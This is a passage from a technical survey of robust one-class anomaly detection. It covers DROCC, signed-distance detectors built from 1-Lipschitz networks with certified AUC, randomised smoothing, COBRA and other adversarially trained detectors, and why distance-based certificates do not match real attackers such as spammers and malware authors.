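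On CIFAR-10, with each class in turn as the benign one, DROCC averaged an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Deep SVDD. When Goyal and colleagues replaced the search with random points at the same distance, the average fell to 0.69. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random points rarely land where the network makes mistakes.

DROCC fails when distance in the feature space is a poor guide to what is benign. In one test, benign points lay on a sine curve in two dimensions, and DROCC learned the curve well. After the researchers added eight dimensions of random noise, r had to be much larger, and the boundary became about as inaccurate as those of a one-class support vector machine and Deep SVDD.

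A variant called DROCC-LF uses a few labelled negatives to learn which features to ignore, and it recovered the curve. The researchers also trained it on handwritten zeros as the benign class and ones as the negatives, then included zeros with half their pixels masked in the test. At a threshold that let through 3% of the negatives, DROCC-LF accepted 99.4% of the genuine zeros, while an ordinary two-class network accepted only 54%. As in one-and-a-half-class systems, a few examples of the other class helped most when the detector also modelled the benign class.

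Another weakness is that the radius is hard to choose from benign data alone. If it is too large, the detector accepts anomalies near the benign data, and if it is too small, the network overfits or fails to train. The radii chosen for CIFAR-10 ranged from 8 for aeroplanes to 40 for birds. The search also never goes further than γr from a training example, so the training objective does not prevent the detector from accepting inputs beyond that distance.

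### A score that measures distance

A different approach limits how fast the detector's score can change. Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train a network to estimate the signed distance to the edge of the benign data:

S(x) = distance from x to the edge if x is inside, and minus that distance if x is outside

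Moving an input by some amount can't change its distance to the edge by more than that amount. The network has the same property by construction, for all inputs x and z:

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖

A function that satisfies this is called 1-Lipschitz. Here ‖·‖ is straight-line (l2) distance. Each layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves distances, and then sorts the resulting values within small groups, which can't increase distances. A chain of these steps therefore can't increase distances either.

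The method starts with negatives spread evenly over a box that contains the benign data. It trains the network to separate the two, moves the negatives along the slope of the score towards the current boundary, and trains again. With y = 1 for benign examples and y = −1 for negatives, the loss is

λ max(0, m − y f(x)) − y f(x)

The first term penalises scores that are on the wrong side of zero or within a margin m of it. The second rewards pushing benign scores up and negative scores down as far as possible. Since the score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the best score changes at exactly that rate, which makes it a distance. Béthune and colleagues prove that the ideal network learns the signed distance, up to the margin, if the negatives fill the box except for a narrow gap around the benign data.

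The detector treats anything outside the box as an anomaly, so its acceptance region is always bounded. But the box contains every possible image, so for images, closure depends on what the network learns inside it.

The 1-Lipschitz constraint matters as well as the negatives. For a conventional network trained on negatives generated in the same way, the largest change in score was 27 to 1,421 times the size of a small input change, depending on the dataset. The same magnification weakens one-class regions in a network's feature space.

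### The certificate

Adding a change δ to an input gives

f(x) − ‖δ‖ ≤ f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + ‖δ‖

If the detector accepts scores of at least t, a malicious input x with a lower score f(x) stays flagged under every change smaller than t − f(x). This guarantee, called a certificate, holds whatever search method the attacker uses. It also holds for a badly trained detector, though such a detector may accept the malicious input unaltered.

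Suppose the threshold is 0 and a 28 by 28 image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, scores −0.5. An attacker has to change the image by an l2 distance of at least 0.5. If she spreads the change evenly over all 784 pixels, each one changes by 0.5/28 = 0.018, or about 4.6 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. If she changes only one pixel, it has to change by about 128 levels.

*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) shows that the robustness bound is exact if the score f(x) is the true signed distance to the boundary. The same analysis shows that moving an input by |f(x)| along the gradient, towards the boundary, reaches it. An attacker with perfect knowledge of a perfectly trained detector can therefore compute the smallest change needed to get an input accepted.

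The same bound gives a certified AUC. Ordinary AUC is the share of benign-malicious pairs in which the benign input scores higher. An attacker who can change both inputs by e can lower the benign score and raise the malicious score by e each, so the order is safe only if the benign score is higher by more than 2e.

For example, take benign scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and malicious scores of 0, −0.2 and −0.6. All nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 1. With e = 0.3, six of the nine pairs differ by more than 0.6, so the certified AUC is 0.67. If the attacker changes only malicious inputs, as a spammer does, a difference of more than 0.3 is enough. Eight pairs meet that condition, so the certified AUC rises to 0.89.

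Béthune and colleagues certified detectors for handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10, again using each class in turn as the benign one:

| Size of change (l2) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.955 | 0.574 |
| 8/255 | 0.932 | 0.531 |
| 16/255 | 0.899 | 0.488 |
| 36/255 | 0.784 | 0.384 |
| 72/255 | 0.575 | 0.225 |

These values allow for changes to both classes. Against an attacker who changes only malicious inputs, the values at 36/255 hold up to 72/255.

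The MNIST results are useful but uneven. At 72/255, the certified AUC is 0.96 when the benign class is the digit 0 or 1, but only 0.14 when it is the digit 2. On CIFAR-10, the certified AUC is below chance from 16/255 onwards. Even without an attack, the detector does worse on this dataset than Deep SVDD, which has an AUC of 0.648.

A certified value is only a lower limit. Béthune and colleagues found that the detector resisted actual l2 attacks much better than Deep SVDD did, especially on CIFAR-10. On 19 tabular datasets, it ranked 7.1 on average among 15 methods, compared with 4.5 for the best. But when they trained it on photographs of cats and tested it on rejecting dogs, its AUC barely exceeded 0.55. They attribute such failures partly to the use of straight-line distance between pixel values, which poorly measures how similar two photographs are.

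### Certificates by adding noise

Randomised smoothing can certify an existing detector without changing its architecture. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and records the share p that the detector flags. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such methods, explains that this also limits how fast a score can change. An input change of size e changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most e/σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

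Suppose σ = 0.25 and the detector flags 99% of the noisy copies of a malicious image. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the majority verdict can't change unless the attacker moves the image by at least 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

The method works poorly with a tight one-class region. In an image of 784 pixels, this noise has a typical length of 0.25 × 28 = 7, so noisy copies of benign images would probably fall outside the region too. The designer would have to train on noisy benign images and accept a looser region.

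Smoothing is also slow. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, and the certificate still has a chance, usually under 0.1%, of being wrong. *LipNeXt* extends 1-Lipschitz methods to networks with billions of parameters. Larger networks may learn more complicated boundaries, but they don't make pixel distance a better measure of content.

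### Novelty detectors trained against attacks

Most of the recent work aims for robustness in tests and gives no certificate. COBRA, a detector by Mirzaei and colleagues, makes its negatives by severely distorting benign images, for example by rotating them, blurring them, or cutting them up and rearranging the pieces. Some distorted images still look normal, so a separate model of the benign data checks each one, and COBRA distorts those images again until they look anomalous.

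COBRA then uses contrastive training, which teaches a network to place two slightly altered copies of an image close together and different images far apart. In its ordinary form, this also pushes benign images away from one another, which leaves less room between the benign class and the anomalies. Mirzaei and colleagues call these pairs of benign images "spurious negative pairs". COBRA adds a term that pushes each image away from its own distorted version, and it trains on attacked versions of both.

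One study compared detectors on ten image datasets. The attacker altered both benign images and anomalies, changing each pixel value by at most 4 levels in small images and 2 in large ones. The detectors included Transformaly, which had the highest average AUC on unaltered images, and the detector from *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025), which uses features from a network already trained to resist attacks.

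| Detector | AUC, unaltered | AUC, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.673 | 0.041 |
| Transformaly | 0.881 | 0.041 |
| Signed distance | 0.645 | 0.297 |
| *Killing it with Zero-Shot* | 0.804 | 0.397 |
| COBRA | 0.841 | 0.658 |

An AUC of 0.041 means that in nearly all pairs of an altered anomaly and an altered benign image, the anomaly looked more normal. The signed-distance detector's low result is consistent with its certificate, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 4 levels gives an l2 distance of about 222/255, three times the largest certified size.

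Robustness cost COBRA some accuracy. With ordinary training instead of adversarial training, its AUC on unaltered images was 0.907.

Some of COBRA's results under attack are hard to believe. On MNIST, the reported AUC rises from 0.928 without an attack to 0.964 with one, and on MVTec AD's photographs of carpet it rises from 0.607 to 0.849. An effective attack can't make a detector more accurate, since the attacker could leave the images alone. Either the attack's search failed on these images or the figures contain errors. Without MNIST, COBRA's average under attack is 0.624, still well above the others.

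The best negatives also vary with the data. On MVTec AD, rotation alone gave an AUC of 0.13 under attack, compared with 0.75 for COBRA's mixture. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, rotation alone did slightly better than the mixture (0.58 against 0.57). A designer without anomalies to test on would have to guess which distortions resemble the anomalies he will face.

Other detectors from 2025 show a similar drop in accuracy under attack. *RODEO* (2025), which also generates outliers for training, reports an AUC of 0.874 on CIFAR-10, falling to 0.702 under attack. *PatchGuard* (2025) reports better robustness than RODEO and finds that existing detectors remain vulnerable even when adversarial training is added.

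*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests detectors that have only a few example images. An attack lowered their AUC from over 0.75 to between 0.21 and 0.34. With four examples, the defence raised the AUC under attack to 0.76 on MVTec AD and to about 0.6 on two other industrial datasets. It lowered AUC on unaltered images by at most 3.1 percentage points. The attack targets a trained stand-in for the detector's score, so an attack on the score itself might do more damage.

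### One-class objectives inside an ordinary classifier

Mygdalis and Pitas train an ordinary image classifier with one-class objectives. They fit a ball around each class's features at two layers of the network and penalise examples that fall outside their own class's ball or inside another class's. Two further terms in the objective make features of the same class point in similar directions without spreading them apart.

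Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose from 93.4% to 94.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell slightly, from 74.0% to 73.6%. The researchers then crafted attacks on an ordinary network and tried them on the defended ones. Their network classified 65.1% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 57.6% to 61.6% for three related defences. On CIFAR-100, one of those defences classified 46.9% correctly, compared with 45.0% for their network.

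Mygdalis and Pitas chose transferred attacks so that a flat or misleading slope couldn't make the network look robust. These attacks don't show how well it would resist an attacker who knows its parameters. The network also assigns every image to one of its classes and never uses the balls to reject one, so training it to form compact classes doesn't give it a closed acceptance region.

### Limits on distance and limits on function

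Certificates and adversarial training are suited to defending against an attacker who has to keep her changes small. Even then, a change that looks small can be large in l2 distance, which grows with the number of pixels. The attack on the combined system for median filtering, described earlier, had a mean squared error of 0.60. For a greyscale photograph of one million pixels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that is an l2 distance of about 3.0, almost eleven times the largest size in the certificate table.

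Spammers have to get their message across, but they can change many words. If features record whether words are present, changing k words moves an email by √k. A certificate of 2 therefore covers up to three changed words. Covering 40 words, a typical budget in the spam simulation described earlier, requires a certificate of more than 6.3. No certificate can exceed the distance to the nearest email that the filter accepts. If a spam email differs from that email in 30 listed words, the guarantee covers at most 29 changes.

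Distance is even less useful for measuring what an attacker can do with malware. A packer can change almost every byte of a program while preserving its function, and an attacker can append content of any length. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes smoothing's guarantees as covering additive perturbations, meaning numbers added to an input's values. Rewriting a program isn't a small change of that kind.

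A guarantee is more useful when it matches the changes an attacker can make. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) certifies anomaly detectors under dynamic time warping, a distance that allows for stretching and shifting in time. Monotone malware detectors have such a guarantee against added content of any length.
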